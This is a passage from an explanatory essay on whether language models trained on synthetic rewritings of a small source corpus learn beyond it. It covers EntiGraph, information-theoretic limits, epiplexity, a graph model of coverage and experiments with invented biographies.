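# Can synthetic data make a language model generalise beyond its source corpus, and how can that be measured?

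## What would count as generalising beyond a source corpus?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Synthetic data is training text that a language model has written. Much of it is based on a limited set of documents, called the source corpus, such as a company's manuals or a shelf of textbooks. One model, the generator, reads these documents and writes new text about them, sometimes hundreds of times as much as it read. Another model, the student, which can also be the generator itself, trains on the new text, and researchers test what it has learned. The student may have gained knowledge it can use on new questions, or it may only have memorised more restatements of the source.

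### Training and testing

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every position in a training document the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The quantity to push down is the loss,

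$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. The first and by far the largest round of this is pretraining, which covers trillions of tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes as OpenAI's chief scientist that most other techniques in modern AI only harness what this one simple process produces.

Continued pretraining trains an already pretrained model further on new documents, still by next-token prediction. Fine-tuning is usually shorter and uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, often instructions paired with good answers. The distinction between the two is not sharp.

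In a closed-book test, the student model answers from its parameters alone. In an open-book test, the tester puts the source, or passages from it, into the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this with a search program that finds passages that look relevant and adds them to the question. In either test, the model may also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

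In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with a source corpus of 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, had the generator, GPT-4 Turbo, list the people, places and ideas in each document and then write about how pairs and triples of them relate. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the source. They then continued pretraining the student, the open model Llama 3 8B, on the synthetic text. Its closed-book accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), its accuracy was 60.35% before the continued pretraining and 62.60% after.

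So training on the synthetic text alone produced about 80% of the gain that came from looking things up. That is a large effect, but we can't tell from this figure what kind of learning produced it. Each question had four options, so blind guessing would score 25%, but the student scored 39.49% before training on any of the synthetic text. Some of the questions must therefore be answerable through general knowledge or sensible guessing.

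### Why the question matters

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and forecasts that, if trends continue, models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The shortage varies by language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government now plans national datasets for AI.

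None of this has brought progress to a halt. OpenAI has published the loss of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. (A falling loss does not reveal which data produced it.)

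The other reason is that some text is scarce by nature. A firm's internal documents, or the literature of a narrow speciality, may state each fact only once, and models learn badly from single statements. Yang and colleagues note that a 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens, while the leading open models of 2024 trained on 15 trillion. If synthetic text can make up for that inefficiency, an organisation could use it to teach a model its own small collection. But RAG would be the better choice if the model only memorises restatements.

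### Five questions about Mara and Odo

Take a source corpus of three sentences.

- Mara is married to Odo.
- Odo was born in Lund.
- Mara's firm makes clocks.

A generator writes a few thousand tokens about them, and a student model trains on that text. The table gives one test question for each of five levels.

| Level | Question | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Which town is Odo's birthplace? | Lund | One sentence of the corpus, in other words |
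| Reversal | Who is Odo's spouse? | Mara | One sentence of the corpus, from its other end |
| Combination | Where was Mara's spouse born? | Lund | Two sentences of the corpus together |
| Transfer | (The prompt contains a new text: "Ines is married to Pavel. Pavel was born in Brno.") Where was Ines's spouse born? | Brno | The new text; the old corpus supplied only practice |
| Outside fact | In which country was Odo born? | Sweden | The corpus, plus the location of Lund, which it never gives |

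Models often fail at reversal, even though it looks trivial to a human reader. The combination question is called a two-hop question because it needs two facts. The entity that joins them, Odo, is called the bridge entity and does not appear in the question. A chain of thought makes this test much easier, because a model that first writes "Mara's spouse is Odo" can recall the two facts one at a time. Results for the same student can therefore differ between two studies of combination if it is allowed to write before answering in only one of them.

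Real questions often mix the levels. Answering "What does the firm of Odo's spouse make?" requires both reversing a fact and combining facts, and a wrong answer does not show which step failed. Closed-book questions also have to make clear what they are about. Yang and colleagues reused questions written for readers with the article in front of them ("What does the author think about..."), so they added the article's title and author to each question.

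### What a text implies

Logic has a name for everything that a set of statements settles. The deductive closure of a set $S$ is the collection of all statements that follow from it,

$$\mathrm{Cn}(S) = \{\, q : S \vdash q \,\},$$

where $S \vdash q$ means that one can deduce $q$ from $S$. The closure of the three sentences contains "Odo was born in Lund", "Odo is married to Mara" (given that marriage is mutual, which is part of what the word means) and "Mara's spouse was born in Lund". So restatement, reversal and combination all stay inside it. A student that answers such questions has gone beyond the wording of its source, and perhaps beyond any single sentence in it, without going beyond its information.

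People believe, at least roughly, what follows from their other beliefs, but next-token training does not give a model the same property. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) observe that training makes the statements in the data probable, but not necessarily their logical consequences. In their example, a model cannot say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but may answer correctly when the prompt mentions that he lived from 1889 to 1977. Such a model can deduce the answer from premises in its prompt without having the answer stored in its parameters. To address this, they have the model write out what follows from a statement, filter the results for consistency, and train the model on those that pass.

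The Chaplin example also shows how loosely "follows from" can be used. Someone who was born in 1889 and died in 1977 could have been 87 or 88 at death. Akyürek and colleagues count a statement as implied when it is true with high probability given the starting text, which is a weaker condition than logical entailment.

Background knowledge can also add to what follows from a source. "Odo was born in Sweden" is not in the closure of the three sentences, but it is once we add the premise that Lund is in Sweden. Write $K$ for the generator's prior knowledge. The statement then belongs to $\mathrm{Cn}(S \cup K)$ but to neither $\mathrm{Cn}(S)$ nor $\mathrm{Cn}(K)$, because the source does not say that Lund is in Sweden and $K$ contains nothing about Odo. One of the consequences in Akyürek and colleagues' illustration is of this type. They start from the deliberately false statement that country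 music originated in the United Kingdom, which does not mention trains, and add the fact that the steam train was invented there. It follows that both come from the same country. Whether that counts as going beyond the source depends on whether one measures from $S$ or from $S \cup K$, and papers do not always make the choice explicit.

Some facts outside the corpus still cannot be inferred. The corpus does not give the year Mara's firm opened, and background knowledge cannot supply it because Mara is fictional. Any year the student gives is therefore fabricated.

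Transfer does not fit this scheme, because a closure contains statements and the ability to link two facts in a new text is not a statement. If the synthetic text spells out many inferences of the form "Mara's spouse is Odo, Odo was born in Lund, so...", the student may learn to link facts this way and do the same with a new text about Ines and Pavel, even though it learned nothing about Ines in training. It would then have gone beyond its source in a different sense.

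The closure can contain surprising consequences. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the EntiGraph paper, ends with a chapter on Einstein's equations of general relativity. Einstein published them in 1915, found two years later that they did not allow a static universe with matter in it, and added a term to force one. In 1929 Hubble showed that distant galaxies recede, as the original equations would have led one to expect. The equations had this consequence before Einstein accepted it. Yang presents this as a suggestive analogy and a personal view, which seems right, because the example shows that a consequence can be news but leaves open whether a language model could find one like it.

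"Beyond the source" can mean beyond its wording, its separate sentences, its subject or its information, and studies that seem to disagree are often testing different meanings. Yang and colleagues tested their model with questions about the same books their synthetic text came from. Kang and Ardalani (2025) trained more than a thousand models to compare synthetic with natural text in pretraining. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, but a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. They measured general prediction, so the result is not evidence for or against claims about how well a student model has learned a particular book.

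### What can raise the score

Suppose the student does better on questions about Mara and Odo after training on the synthetic text. The improvement has five possible causes, and more than one can apply at once.

The facts may simply have become easier to recall. The corpus mentions Odo's birthplace once; the synthetic text may mention it in forty different sentences. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model needs hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, and on that account repetition in new words is already worth a lot. (Whether rewriting can add anything in the strict sense of information theory is a separate puzzle.)

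The generator may also have written out consequences that the source leaves implicit. Yang and colleagues describe a source in which A appears with B in some sentences and B with C in others. A student trained on it may learn both links and still not connect A with C, while EntiGraph can produce a passage about A and C directly. If the synthetic text contains "Mara's spouse comes from Lund", the student can answer the combination question by recalling that sentence, because the generator has already combined the facts. A correct answer then shows that the student learned the fact, but it is little evidence that the student can combine facts for itself.

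Another possible cause is knowledge that the generator already had. The generator might write "Odo, who grew up in Sweden" when the source doesn't say where he grew up. *It's All Training* (2026), which proposes a rival recipe that stays closer to its sources, objects that EntiGraph can introduce claims absent from the source and that a generator's errors pass to the student. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of their text by hand against a few of the books and found nothing factually incorrect. This gives some reassurance about errors, but less about true additions, which a search for mistakes could easily miss. They also note that their student scored 56.22%, above GPT-4's closed-book score of 51.30%, so GPT-4's prior knowledge cannot explain the whole result. It could still explain part of it, and Yang's thesis asks whether the gain was "genuine learning, or merely distillation from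 a stronger teacher".

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, found that models can improve when fine-tuned on text they generated themselves without a prompt, with no source corpus or separate generator. They attribute this to the training amplifying abilities the models already had, which fits their finding that a model's own text helped it more than text from stronger models with different training. An improvement after training on synthetic text is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model learned anything from a source corpus.

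Practice in the test's format is the least interesting cause of a higher score, and it is easy to overlook. A student model that has read thousands of question-and-answer pairs gets better at answering questions on any subject. This is a smaller worry for EntiGraph, which writes prose about relations, than for methods that generate quizzes. Another way to address it is to measure something that has no question format. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compares models trained on synthetic text from a limited stock of human writing with models that reread the same stock. On three collections of ordinary text kept out of training, synthetic text lowered the loss from 2.855 to 2.771, from 3.359 to 3.242 and from 2.923 to 2.772. The two larger drops came on the collections that least resembled the training data. Quiz practice would not explain that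 pattern, but better recall, better general skill or knowledge from the generator might.

The fifth cause is a measurement error: test items, or close paraphrases of them, may have leaked into the training text. This contamination can be hard to distinguish from the method working as intended, because both can produce the same sentence. For example, the generator might deduce "Mara's spouse was born in Lund" from the corpus, in which case the student learns a consequence of its source. But the generator might also write that sentence because the test question was in its own pretraining data, in which case the student is trained on a leaked answer. Later checks try to separate the two cases.

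## How can rewriting a text add anything to what a model learns?

A generator can turn three sentences about Mara and Odo into three thousand, but all its information about the couple comes from the original three. Taken at face value, a theorem from information theory implies that a student model can learn nothing about the couple from the three thousand sentences that it could not have learned from the three. The theorem is correct, so if rewriting helps, the explanation must lie in its assumptions.

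### The objection

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a reader believes that Odo was born in one of four towns, two of them Swedish, and considers all four equally likely. Singling out one of four equal possibilities takes two yes-or-no answers, so the reader's uncertainty is 2 bits. A document that names Lund removes all of it and therefore carries 2 bits about Odo's birthplace. A document that gives only the country leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit. In symbols,

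$$I(X;W) = H(W) - H(W \mid X),$$

where $W$ is the part of the world in question, $X$ is the document, $H(W)$ is the uncertainty about $W$ before reading and $H(W \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Now let a generator produce a new text $Y$ from $X$ and nothing else. The data processing inequality states that

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W).$$

If the document gives only the country, rewriting it cannot recover the town. The generator might still write "Odo was born in Lund", and it would be right half the time, but a reader who knew it was a guess would learn nothing from it.

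The proof takes two lines. There are two ways to split up what $X$ and $Y$ together reveal about $W$:

$$I(X;W) + I(Y;W \mid X) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W \mid Y).$$

The generator saw only $X$, so $Y$ adds no information about $W$ beyond what $X$ already contains, and $I(Y;W \mid X) = 0$. Therefore $I(Y;W) = I(X;W) - I(X;W \mid Y)$. The subtracted term cannot be negative, so $Y$ cannot contain more information about $W$ than $X$ does. Random sampling by the generator does not help, because a random draw is independent of where Odo was born.

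In *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove that a synthetic sample generated from a real one adds no Fisher information to it, however large the synthetic sample is. Fisher information measures how precisely a sample pins down an unknown quantity, such as the average height in a population. If synthetic data did add information, a pollster could interview a hundred people and shrink the margin of error by having a computer generate a million more like them.

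But the inequality only sets an upper limit, and a student trained on the source may have learned far less than that. A model that has read "Odo was born in Lund" once may be unable to answer any question about Odo, even though the sentence carries the full 2 bits. If it can answer after training on forty rewordings, it has learned more without exceeding the limit.

This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why rewording should work. To explain that, we need a measure that can show when one version of a text is easier to learn from than another. Mutual information can't show this, because it is the same for a text and for any scrambled copy that someone could in principle unscramble.

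### Readers with limited computation

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepting encrypted enemy messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone else they are close to useless. Decryption uses only the messages and public knowledge, so it cannot increase the mutual information between the messages and the plans, but it makes that information usable to people who could not break the encryption themselves.

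Their remedy is to fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed prediction methods and measure uncertainty by how well the best of those methods does:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(W \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](W)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to W) = H_{\mathcal V}(W) - H_{\mathcal V}(W \mid X).$$

Here $f[X](W)$ is the probability that method $f$ gives to the true answer after seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(W)$ is the corresponding entropy for methods that see nothing. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, $I_{\mathcal V}(X \to W)$ is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, the data processing inequality can fail. For an encrypted text $X$ and a decryption procedure $t$, Xu and colleagues get $I_{\mathcal V}(t(X) \to W) > I_{\mathcal V}(X \to W) \approx 0$.

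The same thing can happen without cryptography. Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only methods that look up one sentence at a time and cannot combine two. From "Mara is married to Odo" and "Odo was born in Lund", such a method cannot tell where Mara's spouse was born. It can if the text also includes "Mara's spouse was born in Lund". The added sentence contains no new information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the answer usable by the method. The definition doesn't settle whether a real student has a similar limit, which has to be tested by experiment.

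Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that usable information has two shortcomings. It limits the computation used to make a prediction but not the computation used to find the prediction method, so the best method in $\mathcal{V}$ may be infeasible to train. It also measures only how unpredictable something remains, but what matters for training is how much the model has learned. They propose a measure of this called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

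The idea comes from data compression. One way to send someone a dataset $D$ is to send a program $P$ that assigns probabilities to possible data, followed by the data in a code that $P$ makes shorter. A better program costs more bits itself but saves bits on the data. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, take the one with the lowest total cost:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \tfrac{1}{P(D)}\right] \right\}, \qquad S_T(D) = |P^\star|, \qquad H_T(D) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \tfrac{1}{P^\star(D)}\right].$$

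The length of the winning program, $S_T$, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that a reader with this much computing time can extract. The rest, $H_T$, measures what still looks random to that reader. Both are close to zero for the sequence 010101..., while the output of a good pseudorandom number generator has a huge $H_T$ and almost no $S_T$, even though a short program generated it.

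Finzi and colleagues show that computation can create such structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule repeatedly updates each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. By Shannon's measure, the last row adds no information because the first row determines it. The models learned rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, almost immediately, and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, the loss kept falling as training went on, which indicates that there was a lot to learn. The three programs are nearly identical and use the same amount of computation, so how much a model can learn from the output depends on which rule produced it.

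They advise avoiding transformations that are simple and quick to undo. That would favour working out a text's consequences over swapping its words for synonyms. But automata are very different from company manuals, so the advice is a plausible extrapolation rather than a result about documents.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simple estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss:

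$$|P| \approx \sum_{i} \left( \log \tfrac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log \tfrac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)} \right),$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th piece of training data and $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on that piece. If the losses at four successive steps are 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and the finished model would have a loss of 3 bits on each piece, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. Data that the model masters at once gives a small area, and so does data on which it never improves.

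The simple estimate is a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result may not be a bound on anything, and it does not guarantee that the implied program runs within the time limit. A more rigorous method trains a student on samples from a teacher model and adds up the gap between the two at each step, but it is typically two to ten times slower. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, although both methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

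Epiplexity does not guarantee transfer to any specific task, as a chess experiment shows. Models were trained on the same games in two formats, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first makes the moves harder to predict and gives higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the board-first model was significantly better at judging which side had the advantage and by how much, but the two models were equally good at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

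Epiplexity is also limited as a measure of what a student has learned about a source, because its definition does not include $W$. A long, consistent set of fabrications about Odo could therefore have high epiplexity. The measure helps explain how a rewritten text can give a student more to learn, but it doesn't show whether that content is true or came from the source.

### Where outside information gets in

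The data processing inequality also assumes that the generator works from $X$ and nothing else, which is rarely the case in practice. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, build a theory on this point. They call a pipeline closed if the source data is its only connection to $W$. If a model in a closed pipeline writes text, trains on it, and repeats, its information about $W$ can only stay the same or fall with each round. An open pipeline has an external signal $E$, which carries information about $W$ that the source lacks:

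$$I(W;E \mid X) > 0.$$

For the trained student $Z$ the bound then becomes

$$I(Z;W) \le I(X;W) + I(W;E \mid X).$$

The signal can be a program that tests code, a proof checker, a fixed set of grading rules, a teacher model that stays fixed as the student changes, or the generator's own earlier training. Suppose the source gives only Odo's country, the generator writes one sentence for each of the four towns, and checking a birth register removes the three false ones. The remaining sentence carries 2 bits of information. One came from the source and the other from the register, while the generator only supplied the candidates.

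Li, Sun and Deng also describe a closed loop from their own work. They trained a judge model to decide whether answers met a user's requirements, but the judge had to infer those requirements, and each round trained it on its own previous verdicts. The judge accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers stayed the same and each critique looked reasonable by itself.

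Their main claim, that synthetic data improves a model only when the pipeline is open, is too strong. A closed pipeline cannot add Shannon information, but it may still help a model answer more questions correctly. For example, a model that works out where Mara's spouse was born and trains on the answer gains no Shannon information, but it may now answer a question it used to get wrong. Yang also reports that a model can improve on its own pretraining by using text it generates from a fixed set of human documents, without an outside model as teacher.

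The proof checker also doesn't fit the theory well. Whether a proof is valid follows from the rules of logic, so a reader with unlimited computation who already knew those rules would learn nothing from the checker's verdict. A language model can learn from the verdict because its computation is limited. So some of what Li and colleagues count as outside information is computation that the student model could not do itself.

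They describe their framework as primarily qualitative, and a signal that meets its criterion raises the limit on what the student could learn without ensuring that it learns more. Even so, the framework gives a reason to list everything that went into the synthetic text before crediting a gain to the source. Dale and colleagues reach a similar view from statistics, treating synthetic data as a way of bringing in prior knowledge. For example, someone who adds rotated copies of photographs to a training set is adding the belief that orientation doesn't matter, which came from a person rather than from the photographs.

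For text, the most likely outside source of information is the generator's stored knowledge. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes a recipe for synthetic pretraining data, acknowledges that a model writing such text may draw on this to add "new knowledge". The recipe reached 50.4% accuracy with its synthetic text, against 46.2% for 20 billion tokens of natural web text. Better presentation could explain that result, and so could facts added by the generator.

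### Training as filling in a graph

EntiGraph is also an open pipeline, because GPT-4 Turbo had learned a great deal before it was given any of the 265 books. Yang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that EntiGraph "rearranges" what the source contains into a form that is easier to learn, rather than creating knowledge. They support this with a small mathematical model that includes only the rearranging.

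The model treats entities as points and each relation in the source as an arrow from one entity to another. Each of the $V(V-1)$ ordered pairs of the $V$ entities has an arrow independently with probability $p = \lambda/V$, so $\lambda$ is roughly the average number of arrows leaving an entity. The student memorises every relation in its training text and learns no others.

Generation proceeds in steps. At each step the generator

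1. draws an ordered pair $(x, y)$ at random from all the pairs;
2. searches the source graph for a shortest path of arrows from $x$ to $y$;
3. writes down the relation between $x$ and every entity along the path, including $y$, or writes nothing if there is no path.

The student memorises the result, and its coverage is the share of all ordered pairs that it knows. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for expected coverage after $t$ steps:

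$$\mathrm{Acc}_t \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right).$$

Coverage starts at $p$, the share of pairs that the source states, and $C$ is the share that generation can eventually add. A fraction $\mu(k)$ of the pairs has a chance $a_k$ of appearing at any given step. If $y$ is close to $x$, it lies on the way to many other entities, so many different draws will record the relation between $x$ and $y$. If $y$ is at the far end of a chain, only a draw of that exact pair will record the relation. Coverage of each group of pairs rises along its own exponential curve, so total coverage follows a mixture of exponentials.

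The curve rises fast, then more and more slowly, and levels off. The slow stretch can be very long, because a relation that appears only when the generator draws that exact pair takes $V(V-1)$ steps on average, which is 9,900 steps for 100 entities and 999,000 for 1,000. This suggests why a method might need hundreds of times as much text as it started with.

Generation can connect $x$ to $y$ only if a path leads from $x$ to $y$, which sets a ceiling on what rewriting can reach. For a large random graph the ceiling is $(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the smallest solution of $\rho = e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$. The expression is a square because two chains of arrows must avoid dying out early, the one leaving $x$ and the one leading back from $y$. In this model, doubling the number of relations the source states per entity, from $\lambda = 1.5$ to $\lambda = 3$, raises the ceiling from about 34% to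 about 88%.

### An example with four entities

If a source states A→B, B→C and C→D, it covers 3 of the 12 ordered pairs of distinct entities. Chaining these relations gives 3 more (A→C, B→D and A→D), so the ceiling is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

At the first step, 9 of the 12 possible draws achieve nothing. Six have no path, and three are relations that the student already knows. Drawing (A, C) adds A→C, and drawing (B, D) adds B→D. Drawing (A, D) adds both A→C and A→D, because C lies on the path. The relation A→C therefore has a chance of 2 in 12 at each step, and the other two have a chance of 1 in 12 each. Expected coverage after $t$ steps is

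$$\frac{3 + \left(1-(10/12)^t\right) + 2\left(1-(11/12)^t\right)}{12}.$$

In the general formula, $p$ and $C$ are both 3/12. One third of the missing pairs have $a = 2/12$, and the other two thirds have $a = 1/12$.

| Steps | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 37.3% |
| 12 | 43.2% |
| 24 | 47.8% |
| 48 | 49.7% |
| No limit | 50% |

The first 12 steps add about 18 percentage points and the next 12 add fewer than 5. The student ends up learning twice as many relations as the source states, even though the generator writes only what the source implies and the student does no reasoning.

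The six unreachable pairs (B→A, C→A, D→A, C→B, D→B and D→C) are the reverses of the six reachable ones. The 50% ceiling therefore comes entirely from treating arrows as one-way. If every relation could be read in both directions, as "is married to" can, all 12 pairs would be reachable and the ceiling would be 100%.

### How well the graph matches a real student

Yang and colleagues report that a mixture of exponentials closely fits the growth in EntiGraph's measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens. This is weaker support than it sounds, because enough exponentials with freely chosen weights can match almost any curve that rises ever more slowly. They also note that other smooth curves that rise and flatten would satisfy the same bounds as the logarithm they use to describe the middle phase. The fit is compatible with the graph, but also with many other accounts of diminishing returns.

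One such account is repetition. In the graph, the student permanently learns a relation from a single statement, so repeating or paraphrasing A→B adds nothing. The graph therefore doesn't capture how rewording can make recall easier.

The assumption that the student never infers anything is doubtful in the actual test, because Yang and colleagues let the student write out a chain of thought before it chose an answer. A student that has memorised A→B and B→C can write down both and conclude A→C. If it always succeeded, its coverage in the example would be 50% from the start, and the synthetic text would add nothing.

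They also give an example of the student going beyond its training text. EntiGraph generates text about one article at a time, but after instruction tuning the student could compare the journalist David Plotz's commentary on American dentistry with his commentary on the film *Fight Club*. This is a single, artificial example, and general skill at comparing any two remembered texts might explain it, but a student that had only memorised relations could not have made the comparison.

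EntiGraph also works on one article at a time, which limits how much its synthetic text can add. If one document states A→B and another states B→C, the graph of the whole corpus contains a path from A to C, but EntiGraph never generates text about it, so the student model has to make the connection itself.

The graph model assumes that the generator makes no mistakes. To check how accurate GPT-4 Turbo is in practice, Yang and his co-authors compared 150 random sentences from EntiGraph's output with the source articles. They judged 53% to be subjective. The articles supported 94.4% of the remaining sentences, about 70 in all, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.9% to 98.6%. In the graph, an unsupported sentence would be an arrow that the source lacks. These errors don't spread, because the generator goes back to the original source at every step and never builds on its own earlier output.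 Other pipelines give the generator more freedom. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), whose generator learns to write new documents related to existing ones, found more factual errors in its synthetic text than in real text.

The subjective sentences make up about half of the sample, and the graph can't represent them, because an interpretation of a character's motives is neither a stated relation nor a path between two such relations. But some of the test questions are about an author's opinions, and these interpretations may be the most useful part of the text for answering them.

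Finally, in the model, the generator adds no facts from outside the source. If it added just D→A to the example, the four entities would form a circle, all 12 pairs would become reachable, and the ceiling would rise from 50% to 100%. There is some evidence that outside knowledge was not the main driver of EntiGraph's growth, since Yang found that a generator about as capable as the student lowered the accuracy curve but left its slope unchanged. Even so, the ceiling depends on the generator's knowledge as well as the source. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about the same collection of books levelled off for every method tested, as the graph would predict. But accuracy would also level off if the student ran out of capacity or the generator started to repeat itself, even with reachable relations still unlearned.

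## Does a model learn a source better from synthetic text than from the source itself?

In EntiGraph's graph model, a student learns a relation permanently the first time it appears in a text. Real language models are much worse at learning from a single mention, as experiments with invented biographies showed a year before EntiGraph appeared.

### Why one statement is not enough

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. A program turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography, picking each sentence from about fifty templates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies and fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"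 They tested the models on the other half. This design largely rules out contamination, because the models had no other training data and the people do not exist.

With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to a certain detail, they predicted the start of that detail correctly more than 99% of the time. But they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model over five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

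Five biographies per person, with varied wording and shuffled sentences, raised the score to 96.6%. Shuffling the same six sentences into five random orders, without rewording them, gave 70%, while five wordings in a fixed order gave 41%.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the details off the model's internal state at various points in a biography. In models that had seen one biography per person, the classifier could name the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer appeared. These models had tied the employer to the preceding details rather than to the name. They had learned something closer to "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta", which doesn't help answer a question that gives only the name. In models trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier could name nearly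 every detail before any of them had appeared in the text.

Giving some people several biographies also raised accuracy on questions about people who had only one. In another approach, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test, the training text included questions about half of the people from the start. Models trained this way scored 86.6% on questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

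The models in these older experiments had between 124 and 682 million parameters and no other knowledge. The students in the studies below mostly had about 8 billion parameters and had already been trained on trillions of tokens, so the older numbers do not carry over to current students. The biography design is still in use. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts it so that no fact can be derived from any other, which separates recall from reasoning. The design can therefore explain why restating a fact in many ways helps, but it cannot show whether a model will combine facts.

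### Ways to rewrite a source

A template program can produce varied versions of invented biographies, but real documents require a language model. The methods differ in where the variety comes from. The table shows what each method might produce from the three sentences about Mara and Odo.

| Method | What the generator receives | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The document and a request to reword it | "Lund is the town where Odo was born." |
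| EntiGraph | The document and two or three entities from it, here Mara and Lund | "Mara's link to Lund is her spouse Odo, who was born there." |
| Active Reading | The document and a study strategy, here "draw a family tree with places" | "Mara, married to Odo (born in Lund)" |
| Focal Rewriting | The same, plus a question to focus on, here "What does Mara's firm make?" | "Mara (her firm makes clocks), married to Odo" |
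| Question-answer pairs | The document and a request for questions, then for answers with explanations | "Where was Mara's spouse born?", with the answer "Mara is married to Odo, who was born in Lund, so Lund." |

Rephrasings of a document vary mostly by chance. Yang and colleagues wrote three prompts, for easy, medium and hard rewordings, and ran them repeatedly on each document with random sampling.

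EntiGraph varies its synthetic text by naming a different pair or triple of the document's entities in each prompt. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so it can supply thousands of different prompts. Yang and colleagues used all the pairs and some of the triples. On average, they turned an article of about 5,000 tokens into 1.7 million tokens of synthetic text.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have the generator propose how to vary the text. They first prompt it for ways to study the particular document, such as making a timeline for a history text, and then prompt it to apply each strategy to the document. In one variant, the first prompt also describes the upcoming test, for example a trivia competition, and asks for questions that might be on it before asking for strategies.

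Focal Rewriting and the question-answer pairs with explanations come from *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han et al., 2026). The paper found that Active Reading varies the style of a text but repeats the same topics, while EntiGraph varies the topics but keeps the same style. Focal Rewriting adds one clause to the Active Reading prompt, telling the generator to focus on a given question. A model also writes the questions. The resulting documents are more diverse in both wording and meaning.

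### The source against its rewritings

Yang and colleagues took their articles and test questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Training on EntiGraph text raised the student model's closed-book accuracy on those questions from 39.49% to 56.22%. Without that training, the model scored 60.35% with RAG.

Training on the articles themselves lowered the model's accuracy below its original 39.49%. Poor tuning seems unlikely to explain the drop, because Yang and colleagues used a separate set of questions to choose the number of passes (four) and mixed in general web text to limit forgetting. They suggest that intensive training on a narrow set of texts may have damaged the model's general command of English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms to be learned. They did not test the two explanations separately.

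Training on rephrased articles worked better than training on the raw articles, but it improved slowly as tokens were added. Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens, when rephrasing was clearly behind EntiGraph, so their comparison covers only about a twelfth of EntiGraph's range. They attribute the gap to a lack of diversity in the rephrased text, but the vocabulary differs little in this respect. Of the two-token runs in the rephrased text, 21% also occur in the source, compared with 23% for EntiGraph. Rephrasing copied slightly more long runs, but still only a fraction of one per cent of them. The texts more likely differ in what they discuss, since EntiGraph prompts a model to relate things that the source may mention pages apart.

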